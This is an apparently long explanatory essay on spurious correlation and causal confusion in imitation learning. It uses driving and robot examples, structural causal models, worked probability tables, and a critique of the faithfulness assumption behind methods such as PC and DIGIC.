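# Spurious correlation and causal structure in imitation learning when a confound holds in every environment

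## Imitation learning, causes and correlates

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task from records of an expert doing it well. The expert may be a human driver, a clinician, a person steering a robot arm, or another program. The records list what the sensors registered and what the expert did at each moment. From them, a learning algorithm builds a policy, a rule that takes an observation and returns an action. The trained policy is called the imitator. A goal like "drive sensibly" is hard to turn into a number, so much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to specify the goal or score the attempts.

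In imitation learning, the expert responds to a few of the many features in an observation, while others merely occur at the same time. An imitator that responds to those other features can agree with the expert on nearly every record and still behave badly when the two sets of features no longer occur together.

### Behavioural cloning

*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) describes behavioural cloning as the simplest and most widely used form of imitation learning. Behavioural cloning treats the expert's records as a prediction problem, in which a policy learns to predict the expert's action from the observation. The algorithm runs the policy on the recorded observations, compares its outputs with the recorded actions, sums the differences into a single number called the loss, and adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to reduce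 it. It repeats these steps, usually many thousands of times.

Bo and Ghassami derive the policies that minimize a squared-error loss when the set of actions is finite. This loss does not depend on why the expert acted. The best deterministic policy picks, for each observation x, the action a with the highest P(A = a | X = x), which is how often the expert took action a when the observation was x. If a policy outputs a score for each action instead, the best scores are those frequencies.

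The usual check is to hold out some of the expert's records during training and measure the policy's error on them afterwards. A low error rules out a policy that has only memorised its examples. But the held-out records come from the same expert on the same roads, so they almost certainly contain any accidental regularity present in the training records.

### The brake light

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with a car. Two neural networks of identical design learn to drive from the same demonstrations. Network A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard. Network B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. On the dashboard sits an indicator light that comes on when the driver presses the brake. Both networks reach a low training loss, and on the road B drives well while A does not, because A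 has learned to brake only when the light is on. The network with more information is the worse driver.

A hypothetical example shows how little this mistake adds to training error. Suppose the car records ten frames a second, the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds, and the light in each frame shows whether the brake was down in the frame before. The driver then brakes in 30 of every 600 frames. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong in only two of the 600: the first frame of braking, when the light is still off, and the first frame after release, when it is still on. The error rate is a third of one per cent, and it would be the same on held-out minutes from the same driver. Recognising a pedestrian from pixels presumably takes much more learning than detecting a light in a fixed position, and it would correct only those two frames. An imitator that follows the rule never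 brakes when it drives, because the light comes on only after the brake has been pressed.

In this example the pedestrian is a true cause of the driver's braking, meaning a recorded feature that the driver's action responds to. Putting a pedestrian in the road would change what the driver does. The light is a spurious correlate, because it predicts the braking but switching it on by hand would not change the driver's action. De Haan and colleagues call such features "nuisance variables" and the failure caused by relying on them "causal misidentification", although "causal confusion", the term in their title, is now more common. They reproduced the failure in several standard control tasks.

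"Spurious" can mislead here, since the correlation between the brake light and braking is as reliable as the car's wiring, not a fluke of a small sample. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), which still uses the brake light as its classic example, attributes the correlation to the hazard on the road. The hazard makes the expert brake and also accounts for the light being on.

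Physical robots make the same kind of mistake. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a target book off a shelf, vertically if another book lay on top of it and horizontally if not. In the demonstrations, the horizontal pull coincided with a white background. The cloned policy succeeded in only 44% of trials. When the background was white, it often pulled horizontally even though a book lay on top, and that book fell.

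### Causes as equations

The claim that switching the light by hand "would leave the driver's foot where it was" concerns something that never happens in the records. To state it exactly takes a model of what produces what. A structural causal model, as Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, define it, gives every variable an assignment of the form

X_i := f_i(direct causes of X_i, noise_i)

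where the noise terms are independent of one another and stand for everything the model leaves out. The graph of the model has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. It keeps the information about which variable depends on which and drops the exact form of the dependence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example, with equations such as Flame := Gas level × Igniter and Meat cooked := Flame × Meat on. The sign := means that the assignment runs in one direction. Turning up the gas raises the flame, but raising the flame with kerosene and a match does not change the gas level.

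Every longer path through a causal graph is built from three basic arrangements of arrows. Kaddour and colleagues borrow an example that contains all three. The season affects both how long a farmer's sprinkler runs and how much rain falls, and the sprinkler and the rain both make the pavement slippery.

- Chain: season → rain → slippery pavement. The season is informative about the pavement because it is informative about rain. Among days with equal rainfall, this route carries no further information.
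- Fork: sprinkler ← season → rain. If the sprinkler runs mostly in the dry months, long sprinkling goes with little rain, although neither affects the other. Within a single season the association along this route disappears.
- Collider: sprinkler → slippery pavement ← rain. Two arrows meet at the pavement. This route carries no association between sprinkler and rain until someone takes the state of the pavement into account.

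The collider surprises most people at first. If a sprinkler runs on half the days in a season, rain independently falls on half, and either one makes the pavement slippery, then the sprinkler has run on two-thirds of the slippery days. On a slippery day without rain, the sprinkler must have run, but on a slippery day with rain, the chance that it ran drops to one half. *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), a tutorial on the blog *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, gives the usual name for this, "explaining away", in which one cause accounts for the slipperiness and makes the other less likely.

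These facts combine into a rule for whole graphs. A path between two variables is any unbroken run of arrows joining them, whichever way the arrows point. Suppose an analyst compares only records that agree on a set of variables Z. A path is blocked if it contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider where neither it nor anything downstream of it is in Z. If every path between X and Y is blocked, Z d-separates X from Y (the d stands for "directional"). On the farm, the season alone d-separates sprinkler from rain, because it blocks the path through the fork and the path through the pavement, a collider, is already blocked. Adding the pavement to Z unblocks that second path, so the season and the pavement together do not d-separate them.

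Under the causal Markov condition, which links the graph to the data, each variable is independent of everything that is not downstream of it, given its direct causes. For example, if we know how much it rained and how long the sprinkler ran, knowing the date doesn't help us guess how wet the pavement is. Any structural causal model with independent noise terms satisfies the condition. The condition is equivalent to requiring that variables d-separated by Z are independent given Z.

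The brake light fits into this notation in three lines, with H for the hazard ahead, A for braking, L for the light and t for the frame:

H_t := h(H_{t−1}, noise)
A_t := f(H_t, noise)
L_t := A_{t−1}

No arrow runs from L_t to A_t. They are connected by the path L_t ← A_{t−1} ← H_{t−1} → H_t → A_t, which is open because it has no collider, so the light predicts the braking. Among frames with the same hazard H_t, the path is blocked, and the light gives no further information about the braking.

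The Markov condition alone does not justify concluding from an independence in the records that an arrow is missing. That inference also requires faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Having H_t in the records also helps a great deal. If the camera misses half the pedestrians, the light carries information about the ones the camera missed, so a cloned policy can predict the expert's actions better by using the light. Bo and Ghassami study this situation, in which the expert acts on something that the learner sees only through noisy measurements.

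### Seeing a value and setting it

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the assignment for X in the model with the constant x and leaves every other assignment unchanged. In the graph, it deletes the arrows pointing into X. X then no longer depends on its usual causes, and the change can affect only variables downstream of X.

P(A | X = x) and P(A | do(X = x)) are therefore answers to different questions. The first selects the occasions on which X happened to equal x, and such occasions tend to differ from the rest in other ways as well. The second makes X equal x on all occasions. On the farm, the joint probability of season t, sprinkler time d, rain r and slipperiness s factorises as

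P(t, d, r, s) = P(t) P(d | t) P(r | t) P(s | d, r)

and the intervention do(D = d) strikes out the factor P(d | t). Observing that the sprinkler ran for a long time is evidence of a dry month. Running it for a long time oneself is evidence of nothing about the month. Kaddour and colleagues also give a starker case, the pressure gauge on an espresso machine. The reading is an excellent guide to the pressure in the boiler, yet somebody who breaks the gauge and forces the needle to zero leaves the pressure as it was.

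The brake light is a gauge of this kind. In the made-up driver's records, the light is on in 30 of the 600 frames and the driver is braking in 29 of those, so P(brake | light on) is about 97%. If the lamp is rewired to stay on throughout, a driver who ignores it still brakes in the same 30 frames, so P(brake | do(light on)) is 5%. The probability is also 5% with the lamp forced off, although P(brake | light off) in the records is about 0.2%. For the hazard, observing it and setting it give the same probability of braking, because in this model no open path joins H_t to A_t other than the causal one.

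Behavioural cloning is a form of supervised learning. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) sorts questions into three layers, called seeing, doing and imagining (what would have happened had someone acted otherwise), and places supervised learning in the layer of seeing. Which features the expert responds to is a question in the layer of doing. Kaddour and colleagues note that information from a lower layer almost never determines the answers in a higher one. De Haan and colleagues point out that, in the car example, setting the dashboard light on or off and watching the driver would answer the question. This experiment requires a driver and a rewired dashboard, so it cannot be done with only an archive of past drives.

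### Records from more than one environment

An archive may, however, contain data from more than one place. An environment is a setting in which data were recorded, with its own distribution over the features. Bo and Ghassami mention hospitals whose devices are calibrated differently and cars with different cameras. They write P_e for probabilities in environment e, and assume that the expert follows the same rule for acting in every environment while the circumstances vary.

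Researchers gather data from several environments in the hope that the variation will partly substitute for an experiment. Suppose a second fleet of cars has a wiring fault that ties the indicator lamp to the headlights instead of the brakes. Drivers there still brake for pedestrians, but P(brake | light on) falls from 97% to 5%. Comparing the two fleets shows that the lamp is an unreliable guide to braking. This works only because the link between lamp and brake broke in one of the fleets. A hundred fleets with ordinary wiring could all show the same 97%, and comparing them would not reveal the problem.

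It is also unclear how much such a number reveals about the direction of causation. Cho (2024) observes in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* that in a purely probabilistic graph, the arrow between two variables can always be reversed without changing their joint probabilities. A table that counts only how often lamp and brake occur together is equally consistent with the driver braking because the lamp is on and the lamp lighting because the driver brakes. Real records narrow the possibilities because they include many more variables, their timing, and sometimes data from many environments. Are records of what an expert saw and did, from one environment or many, enough on their own to tell which features the expert responded to?

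## Three ways a correlate can hold in every environment

When a confound holds in every environment, the correlate can be tied to the action in at least three ways, and a test that exposes one of them may miss another.

One driving example covers all three. Each row of the records describes one moment. Let C = 1 when the traffic light ahead is red, A = 1 when the driver brakes, and S = 1 when a lamp at the side of the road is on. The driver brakes in 95% of the rows with a red light and in 5% of the others, perhaps for pedestrians:

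P(A=1 | C=1) = 0.95
P(A=1 | C=0) = 0.05

Suppose also that the light is red in half the rows, so the driver brakes in half of them. The driver ignores the lamp, so P(A=1 | do(S=1)) and P(A=1 | do(S=0)) are both 0.5.

### Case 1: a noisy copy

A light sensor aimed at the traffic signal switches the lamp. The sensor misreads the signal one time in ten, whether or not the signal is red, so the lamp agrees with the signal in 90% of rows in every environment. The graph is a fork, S ← C → A, in which the signal (C) affects both the lamp (S) and the brake (A), with no arrow between lamp and brake.

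The lamp still predicts braking well:

P(A=1 | S=1) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86
P(A=1 | S=0) = 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14

Only the sensor's error rate has to be the same everywhere. In a town where the light is red in a fifth of the rows, false alarms make up 31% of the lamp-on rows instead of 10%. P(A=1 | S=1) drops to about 0.67 and P(A=1 | S=0) to about 0.07, although the sensor's error rate hasn't changed.

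Cameras that read traffic lights make errors of this sort. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains more than 530,000 nine-second driving scenes from six US cities, with traffic-light states taken from the recording car's sensors. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*, found that 71.7% of those states were missing or unknown. Some of the rest were wrong. In one scene, several cars pull away from a standstill and cross the stop line while the recorded signal is red. The paper's correction method reduced the apparent rate of red-light running from 15.7% to 2.9%. Much of the original rate was presumably sensor error, but the drop is weak evidence that the corrected states are accurate, because Yan and colleagues had no true signal states to compare with and their method deliberately favours states that fit the vehicles' movements.

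A real camera's error rate probably changes with glare and rain, so a constant 10% is an idealisation. Case 1 also assumes that the records contain both the true light and the noisy copy, as they would if somebody added the log from the junction's signal controller.

### Case 2: an exact copy

If a wire from the signal replaces the sensor, the graph is still S ← C → A, but the lamp's assignment becomes S := C. The lamp then predicts braking exactly as well as the signal does, with P(A=1 | S=1) = 0.95 and P(A=1 | S=0) = 0.05.

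In 2,000 rows, the expected counts are as follows, with the number of braking rows in brackets:

| Light and lamp | Case 1, noisy copy | Case 2, exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| Red, lamp on | 900 (855) | 1,000 (950) |
| Red, lamp off | 100 (95) | 0 |
| Not red, lamp on | 100 (5) | 0 |
| Not red, lamp off | 900 (45) | 1,000 (50) |

The zeros matter because they leave P(A=1 | C=1, S=0) undefined in the records with the exact copy. Those records have no rows where the lamp is off at a red light, while the records with the noisy copy have 100. The structural causal model gives a probability of 0.95 when the lamp is forced off at a red light, but that number comes from the assumption that the driver ignores the lamp.

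The US Federal Highway Administration's summary *Red-Signal Enforcement Lights* (2009) describes real lamps of this kind, small lights that technicians mount on a traffic signal and wire to the controller's red-phase output. They let a police officer standing beyond the junction see when the signal is red. Florida had them at more than 500 intersections. They are visible from every side unless someone tapes over part of them, so a passing car's camera could easily record them.

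The summary recommends against red, yellow or green bulbs because drivers might confuse them with the signal. It also cites a Florida study in which the lamps, together with aggressive enforcement, cut red-light violations by 25%. Installing such a lamp can evidently change how people drive, but Case 2 assumes only that whether the lamp is on or off at a given moment doesn't affect whether the driver brakes.

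### Case 3: a hidden common cause

For the last case, take a road with no traffic light that runs past a fire station. The driver brakes on hearing a siren, U, and the camera records no sound. A lamp outside the station usually comes on when an engine leaves. The graph is S ← U → A, and the records have columns for S and A only. The numbers are

P(A=1 | U=1) = 0.95
P(A=1 | U=0) = 0.05
P(U=1) = 0.5 in every environment

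and the lamp agrees with the siren 90% of the time. No real road has a siren half the time, but the figure keeps the arithmetic simple.

Once again P(A=1 | S=1) = 0.86 and P(A=1 | S=0) = 0.14. Both probabilities are the same in every environment because sirens are equally common everywhere. They also match Case 1 when the light is red half the time. Deleting the light column from that Case 1 table would leave the Case 3 table, with 1,000 rows where the lamp is on, 860 of them with braking, and 1,000 rows where it is off, 140 of them with braking. Unlike Cases 1 and 2, Case 3 violates causal sufficiency, the assumption that every common cause of two recorded variables is itself recorded.

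Driving datasets often leave out sound. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) notes that they overwhelmingly favour cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and radar, so sirens from vehicles out of sight are largely absent from the data driving systems learn from. These sirens can be recorded. For *AcousticBEV* (2026), researchers drove around Delft recording with microphones and a lidar at the same time, because few datasets pair audio with labelled lidar scans.

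Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, raise the worry that a learner in a car without a microphone might attribute a driver's reaction to something visible. They also show that a missing sound need not matter. In their toy example, cars in front, behind and to the side are each present with probability one half, and a horn sounds when the number present is odd. The driver acts exactly when the horn sounds, which is always correct. A learner that sees all three positions can work out from the number of cars whether the horn sounded, and so match the driver perfectly. Without the side camera, it scores 0.5 on average whatever policy it uses, against the driver's 1. A hidden cause is therefore harmless if the recorded features determine its value. In Case 3 they do not, because the lamp is the only trace of the siren and is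 wrong one time in ten.

The hidden cause can also be something the expert already knows. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down for ice that nobody can see on the road.

Some hidden causes affect the recorded action without the expert knowing about them. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, write the recorded action as

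a_t = π_E(s_t, u_t^o) + u_t^ε

where π_E is the expert's rule, s_t is the recorded state, u_t^o is what the expert observes but the records omit, and u_t^ε is noise that the expert does not observe either. Their example is airline pricing. Staff set profit margins with the season in mind, and fluctuating operating costs then shift the actual price. The siren belongs in u_t^o, since the driver hears it and decides to brake.

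### Correlates that vary, arise by chance or follow the action

In each of the three cases, the rule that produces the lamp's state is the same in every environment. Many discussions of spurious correlation instead concern correlations that change between environments. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes hypothetical photographs of cows, 80% of them taken on green pasture in one country and 90% in another. The difference suggests that pasture is not part of being a cow. Someone who pools equal numbers of photographs from the two countries without recording the country of each sees only the 85% average, not the difference.

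Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) formalises a similar idea by calling a feature stable if the distribution of the label given that feature is the same in every environment, and unstable otherwise. In the paper's example, which uses coloured images of handwritten digits, the digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment. Colour predicts the label better than shape in some environments, but its relation to the label changes between environments.

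Both definitions require a feature's relation to the action to be constant, but that relation can be constant even if setting the feature by hand would not change the action. Dittrich and Kinne (2025) point out in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency* that a hidden common cause can keep a relation stable across all the observed environments if nothing in them disturbs it.

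An unrelated feature can also match the brake by chance, but more data removes this kind of correlation. Suppose a lamp has no connection with braking and each is on half the time. In eight rows, they match at least seven times with probability 9/256, or about 3.5%. If the records contain 40 independent features of this kind, there is a 76% chance that at least one matches the brake that often. In 100 rows, the chance that a particular unrelated feature matches at least 86 times is below one in a trillion. For the lamps in Cases 1 and 3, more rows only make the estimate of 86% more precise.

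A feature may also predict the action because the action produces it. The dashboard light that de Haan and colleagues describe comes on because the driver brakes, and this correlation holds in every car with ordinary wiring. Braking does not switch on the roadside lamps in the three cases, so they behave the same whether a human or an imitator is driving.

Effects are not always easy to identify among recorded features. Yan and colleagues infer missing traffic light states from how vehicles move. If a car approaches the stop line fast without slowing down, for example, the light was probably green. They use speeds and accelerations from both before and after the moment in question. The "traffic light" column in the corrected data is therefore partly a record of who braked, and a policy trained to predict braking from that column would be predicting braking partly from itself.

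### Environments sampled and environments possible

"Every environment" can mean every environment in the archive or every environment there could be. Arjovsky and colleagues write E_tr for the training environments and E_all for a much larger set that includes hypothetical ones, even one in which somebody switches off the Sun. They illustrate the difference with a small model:

X_1 := noise
Y := X_1 + noise
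X_2 := Y + noise

The task is to predict Y. The noise in the first two lines has variance 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, while the noise in the last line always has variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y from its cause X_1 has a coefficient of 1 in both environments. The best linear prediction from its effect X_2 has a coefficient of about 0.95 in the first and 0.98 in the second, a difference that could be hard to detect in a modest sample. But E_all also contains an environment where somebody sets X_2 to a million. The prediction from X_2 is then roughly 950,000 or more, while Y stays near zero.

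If E_all includes every intervention, no spurious correlate can hold in all of it, because under do(S=1) the lamp is on regardless of what the light or the siren does. A global correlate is therefore one that holds in every environment *sampled*. Adding more towns with the same wiring doesn't break the correlation, as with the fleets of ordinarily wired cars.

Whether this matters in practice depends on where the policy will run. De Haan and colleagues note that relying on a nuisance variable does no harm as long as the training and test distributions are identical. For example, a car could safely brake for the lamp if it drove only where the lamp copies the signal perfectly.

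### Mechanism or collection

In Case 2, a wire keeps the lamp and the light matched. Data collection can produce exactly the same table without a wire. Suppose the lamp is an ordinary street lamp that comes on at dusk, and film crews in every town record red lights only after dark and green lights only by day. Then S equals C in every recorded row, although the two are unrelated on the road.

Let R = 1 for moments that enter the records. Both the light and the lamp affect R, so the graph contains a collider, C → R ← S. Because every row in the archive has R = 1, the path S → R ← C → A is open and the lamp predicts braking. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute the association between cows and green pasture to this kind of selection bias. Dittrich and Kinne add camera artefacts and annotation conventions, which can also recur in every dataset that uses the same equipment or annotator instructions.

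Data collection can easily create a correlation in a robot dataset. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trained a robot policy on two batches of demonstrations, each with its own camera viewpoint and its own instruction. When they gave the policy the second instruction with the camera at the first viewpoint, it carried out the first instruction. Viewpoint and instruction were correlated only because the researchers had never recorded the other pairings.

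They also work out how strong such a tie is when two equally large batches share no viewpoints and no instructions. Within a batch, viewpoint and instruction are independent, so the tie appears only when someone pools the batches. In the pooled data, the viewpoint identifies the batch, which gives exactly one bit of information about the instruction. Divided by the average entropy of the two variables, a measure of their variety in bits, this becomes

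4 / (4 + H)

where H adds up the entropies of viewpoint and instruction within each batch. With one viewpoint and one instruction per batch, H is 0 and the result is 1. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common instructions in each batch, H is 8 and the result falls to a third. Xing and colleagues take this as support for collecting more varied data within each batch. That may well make the shortcut harder to learn, but the viewpoint still identifies the batch without error. To remove that information, the batches have to overlap, for instance by filming both instructions from both viewpoints.

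The film crews could break the correlation between red lights and lit street lamps just as easily, by recording some red lights at noon. Any car trained on their existing archive will encounter a red light with the street lamp off on its first day of driving. An enforcement lamp wired to the signal, however, will keep matching it until the bulb burns out.

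## Faithfulness: reading direct causes off conditional independence

The records in Case 1 suggest that the driver ignores the lamp. At a red light, the driver brakes in 855 of the 900 rows where the lamp is on and in 95 of the 100 rows where it is off, which is 95% either way. When the light is not red, the rate is 5% either way. So A and S are independent given C. The natural inference is that no arrow runs from the lamp to the brake, and a large family of methods automates this inference.

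### From an independence to a missing arrow

The causal Markov condition says that d-separation in the graph implies conditional independence in the data. Inferring direct causes from conditional independence requires the converse, faithfulness. *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) defines a distribution as faithful to a graph if it contains no conditional independences other than those the Markov condition entails.

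Suppose the records are faithful. Since A and S are independent given C, C must d-separate them. But nothing can d-separate two variables with an arrow between them, because a path made of a single arrow has no middle variable to block it. So there is no arrow between S and A in either direction.

Without faithfulness, the same independence could be a coincidence. The driver might respond to the lamp while some other influence offsets the response exactly.

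### The PC algorithm on Case 1

De Haan and colleagues describe the PC algorithm as arguably the most widely used method of this kind. It starts with a line between every pair of variables and deletes the line between any two it finds independent. It tests each pair on its own, then with one other variable held fixed, then with two, and so on. Finally, it adds arrowheads where it can.

Case 1 starts with three lines. All of them survive the tests on pairs alone, since each variable predicts the other two. Holding one variable fixed gives three more tests:

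- Lamp and brake, given the light: 95% against 95% at a red light, 5% against 5% otherwise. They are independent, so PC deletes the line.
- Light and brake, given the lamp: whether the lamp is on or off, the driver brakes in 95% of rows with a red light and 5% of the others. The line stays.
- Light and lamp, given the brake: in the braking rows, the lamp is on 90% of the time if the light is red and 10% of the time if not. The line stays.

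This leaves S — C — A. The light can't be a collider between lamp and brake, because holding it fixed would then have created a dependence between them instead of removing one. Three graphs remain possible: S ← C → A, S → C → A and S ← C ← A. They entail the same independences, so independence tests can't distinguish them. Statisticians call such a set a Markov equivalence class.

Timing rules out the last graph, since the light was red before the driver braked. We would need to know the wiring to tell whether the lamp could be controlling the traffic signal. This hardly matters for the imitator, because the light is the only direct cause of braking in both remaining graphs.

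### DIGIC

An imitator needs to know only the direct causes of the expert's action, not the whole causal graph. *DIGIC* (Chen, Liang and Lin, 2024) tries to identify these causes using data from a single environment, and then clones the expert from them.

The method uses the moral graph, which is the causal graph with an edge added between any two variables that share a direct effect and with the arrowheads removed. A variable's neighbours in the moral graph are its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. The expert acts after seeing the observation, so the action has no effects within its own row, and its neighbours are exactly its direct causes. Under faithfulness, these are the features that still help predict the action when all the others are known.

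For Gaussian variables, the inverse of the covariance matrix gives the moral graph directly, because a zero entry means there is no line between those two variables. The variables in Case 1 are not Gaussian, but the method works there too. The correlation is 0.9 between light and brake, 0.8 between light and lamp, and 0.72 between lamp and brake. In the inverse of this correlation matrix, the entry for light and brake is about −4.7, and the entry for lamp and brake is zero because 0.72 = 0.9 × 0.8.

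Camera images and robot states rarely meet the conditions under which the inverse covariance matches the moral graph. Chen and colleagues therefore train a neural network to compute extra variables from the observation and the action, aiming to make the inverse covariance of the enlarged set match the graph. The inverse yields a mask over the features, and the policy receives only the features the mask keeps. They train this network and the policy together to reduce the imitation loss, then fix the mask for deployment. The mask could be wrong even with unlimited data, because a policy based on a wrong graph can also predict the expert well and so achieve a low imitation loss.

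They make three assumptions:

- Every new environment results from an intervention on observed variables other than the action and the outcome.
- Any value that the direct causes take in a new environment also occurs in the original one.
- The records are faithful to the causal graph.

Chen and colleagues use the first two assumptions to prove that a policy cloned from the direct causes achieves the same outcomes as the expert in every such environment. Faithfulness justifies the search that finds the direct causes, but is not used in this proof. The theorem also assumes that the direct causes are among the recorded features, a substantial assumption missing from the list.

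Their main experiment used six simulated control tasks. They added spurious features to the observations: an environment identifier, and features that depend on a multiplicative factor specific to the environment. They trained in one environment and tested in another with different factors, running each policy for 100 episodes and repeating the procedure ten times. In the original environment, DIGIC nearly matched the expert on most tasks. In the new one, it generally earned more reward than both plain behavioural cloning and the method of de Haan and colleagues.

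Chen and colleagues also counted how many of the spurious features the mask removed:

| Task | Multiplicative features removed | Identifier removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 0 of 1 | yes |
| Acrobot | 0 of 3 | yes |
| Lunar Lander | 0 of 3 | yes |
| Hopper | 1 of 1 | yes |
| Ant | 1 of 3 | yes |
| Half Cheetah | 4 of 5 | yes |

The identifier was probably easy for the mask to remove. If all the training data come from one environment, the identifier is constant, and a constant is independent of everything. The mask removed only six of the 16 multiplicative features, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the features' strong correlation with the true causes. This is a serious limitation, because features strongly correlated with a true cause are the most likely to mislead an imitator. In three of the tasks the mask removed no multiplicative features, so any advantage over behavioural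 cloning in those tasks must have come from something else.

In another experiment on two tasks, they trained on several environments and added a spurious feature that did not vary across the environments. Invariant risk minimization, which looks for relations that hold across environments, did no better than behavioural cloning. Combining it with DIGIC gave the best results of the methods they compared.

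Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later addressed the same problem in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, using a simulated two-armed robot that picks up a red cube and passes it from one arm to the other. An existing policy, trained with six other cubes in view, did drastically worse when they removed those cubes. Their method, Causal-ACT, trains a policy under many random masks over the image features, then uses interventions to find the best mask. They report a substantial improvement. But Causal-ACT builds on de Haan and colleagues' approach and uses no independence tests, so its success is not evidence that such tests work.

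### The case for faithfulness, and some counterexamples

The usual defence of faithfulness is that violations have probability zero. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2003) credits this argument to work by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines and to a 1995 paper by Christopher Meek. If a causal graph is fixed and the strengths of its arrows vary, the strengths that produce an independence the graph doesn't imply form a set of measure zero, just as a line drawn on a page has no area. This holds for discrete variables and for linear models with Gaussian noise. Someone whose uncertainty about the strengths is spread over a continuous range should therefore give violations a probability of zero.

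Uhler and colleagues illustrate this with three variables:

X_1 := noise
X_2 := a·X_1 + noise
X_3 := b·X_1 + c·X_2 + noise

The covariance between X_1 and X_3 is b + ac, so it is zero when b = −ac, even though X_1 affects X_3 both directly and through X_2. In the cube of possible values of (a, b, c), the points that satisfy this equation form a curved surface with no volume. There are six such surfaces, because each of the three pairs of variables gives one with the third variable held fixed and one without.

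Pearl gives a related defence of faithfulness, which Zhang and Spirtes also describe. An independence that comes from the graph survives small changes in the strengths of the arrows, but a coincidental one disappears if any of them changes slightly.

Cancellation is nevertheless easy to imagine. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) recounts a well-known example due to Hesslow. Birth control pills can raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which raises the risk too. In the model above, suppose the effect of the pill on pregnancy is a = −0.5, the effect of pregnancy on thrombosis is c = 0.4, and the direct effect of the pill on thrombosis is b = 0.2. The direct and indirect effects cancel, so the pill looks unrelated to thrombosis.

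Other violations do not depend on fine-tuned strengths. For example, a variable that is 1 exactly when two fair coin tosses differ (their XOR) is independent of each toss, although the two tosses together determine it. Marx and colleagues show that the variable remains independent of each toss even if random errors sometimes flip its value.

The car horn in Kumor and colleagues' example works the same way. It sounds when an odd number of three neighbouring positions contain a car. If the records contain the three positions but not the horn, each position is independent of the driver's action. PC would delete the line between each position and the action in its first round of tests, even though the three positions together determine the action.

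The philosopher Holly Andersen raised a broader objection in 2013. The measure-zero argument treats the strengths of arrows as if they were drawn at random, but evolved systems contain mechanisms that maintain equilibrium by making influences cancel. She argued that violations are likely in such systems, and that near-violations cause the same problems in practice.

The same thing happens in skilled human control. A driver might watch only the speedometer and adjust the accelerator to hold 50 km/h. A good driver stays at almost exactly 50 uphill and downhill, so the recorded speed hardly varies. The accelerator position follows the slope of the road, which the driver never looks at. In the records, the slope therefore predicts the accelerator position very well, while the speed predicts it badly. More skilled experts leave less variation in the variable they control, so it is harder to tell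 from the records that they are responding to it.

### Near-violations in finite samples

Exact violations of faithfulness may have probability zero, but no finite sample can distinguish them from near violations. A correlation estimated from n rows has a standard error of roughly 1/√n, so with 10,000 rows a true correlation of 0.01 is about as large as the standard error.

James Robins and colleagues showed in 2003 that, under faithfulness alone, algorithms such as PC are pointwise consistent but not uniformly consistent. Pointwise consistency means that for any given causal model, the chance of error shrinks to zero as the data grow. Uniform consistency also requires a sample size that keeps the chance of error low for every possible model at once. Without it, someone who doesn't already know the model cannot say how many rows are enough.

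Zhang and Spirtes explain the source of the difficulty with two models of four variables. In the first, X_3 affects X_4 with a fixed strength, while in the second, X_4 affects X_3. If the other effects are weak enough, the two models produce almost identical data, however strong X_3's effect on X_4 is in the first.

They propose two stronger assumptions that would restore uniform consistency. λ-strong-faithfulness applies to Gaussian variables and requires every partial correlation (a correlation with other variables held fixed) to exceed some threshold λ in size unless the graph makes it zero. The standard algorithms then work without modification, but the assumption rules out weak arrows, which is a demanding restriction on real systems. The k-Constraint allows weak arrows and requires only that a small partial correlation indicate a small direct effect, but the algorithm must sometimes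 return "no conclusion".

How demanding is strong faithfulness? Uhler and colleagues measured the share of all possible arrow strengths that violate it, with each strength drawn evenly between −1 and 1. The surfaces in the cube now have thickness, so they take up volume. For a tree, in which exactly one path connects any two variables, at least

1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1)

of the volume violates the assumption, where p is the number of variables. With ten variables and λ = 0.01, that is about 9%. If the lines form a single ring, the corresponding bound is 37%. If one variable influences eight others that all influence a tenth, it is above 99.9%, because the many routes between the first and last variables give many opportunities for cancellation.

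In their simulations of random graphs with ten variables and an average of two neighbours each, about 90% of the models violated strong faithfulness at λ = 0.01, and about 70% did so even at λ = 0.001. Excluding weak arrows reduced violations in trees but made hardly any difference in graphs with many parallel routes.

These percentages depend on drawing the strengths uniformly, and there is no reason to expect real systems to follow that distribution. Still, I think they show that faithfulness isn't a safe assumption in practice just because violations have measure zero.

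### What the order of events buys

Much of this criticism concerns algorithms that have to infer the order of the variables. In imitation learning we know that the action comes last. Uhler and colleagues note that if the order of their three variables were known, checking whether each arrow's own coefficient is zero would be enough, and the problems with faithfulness would not arise.

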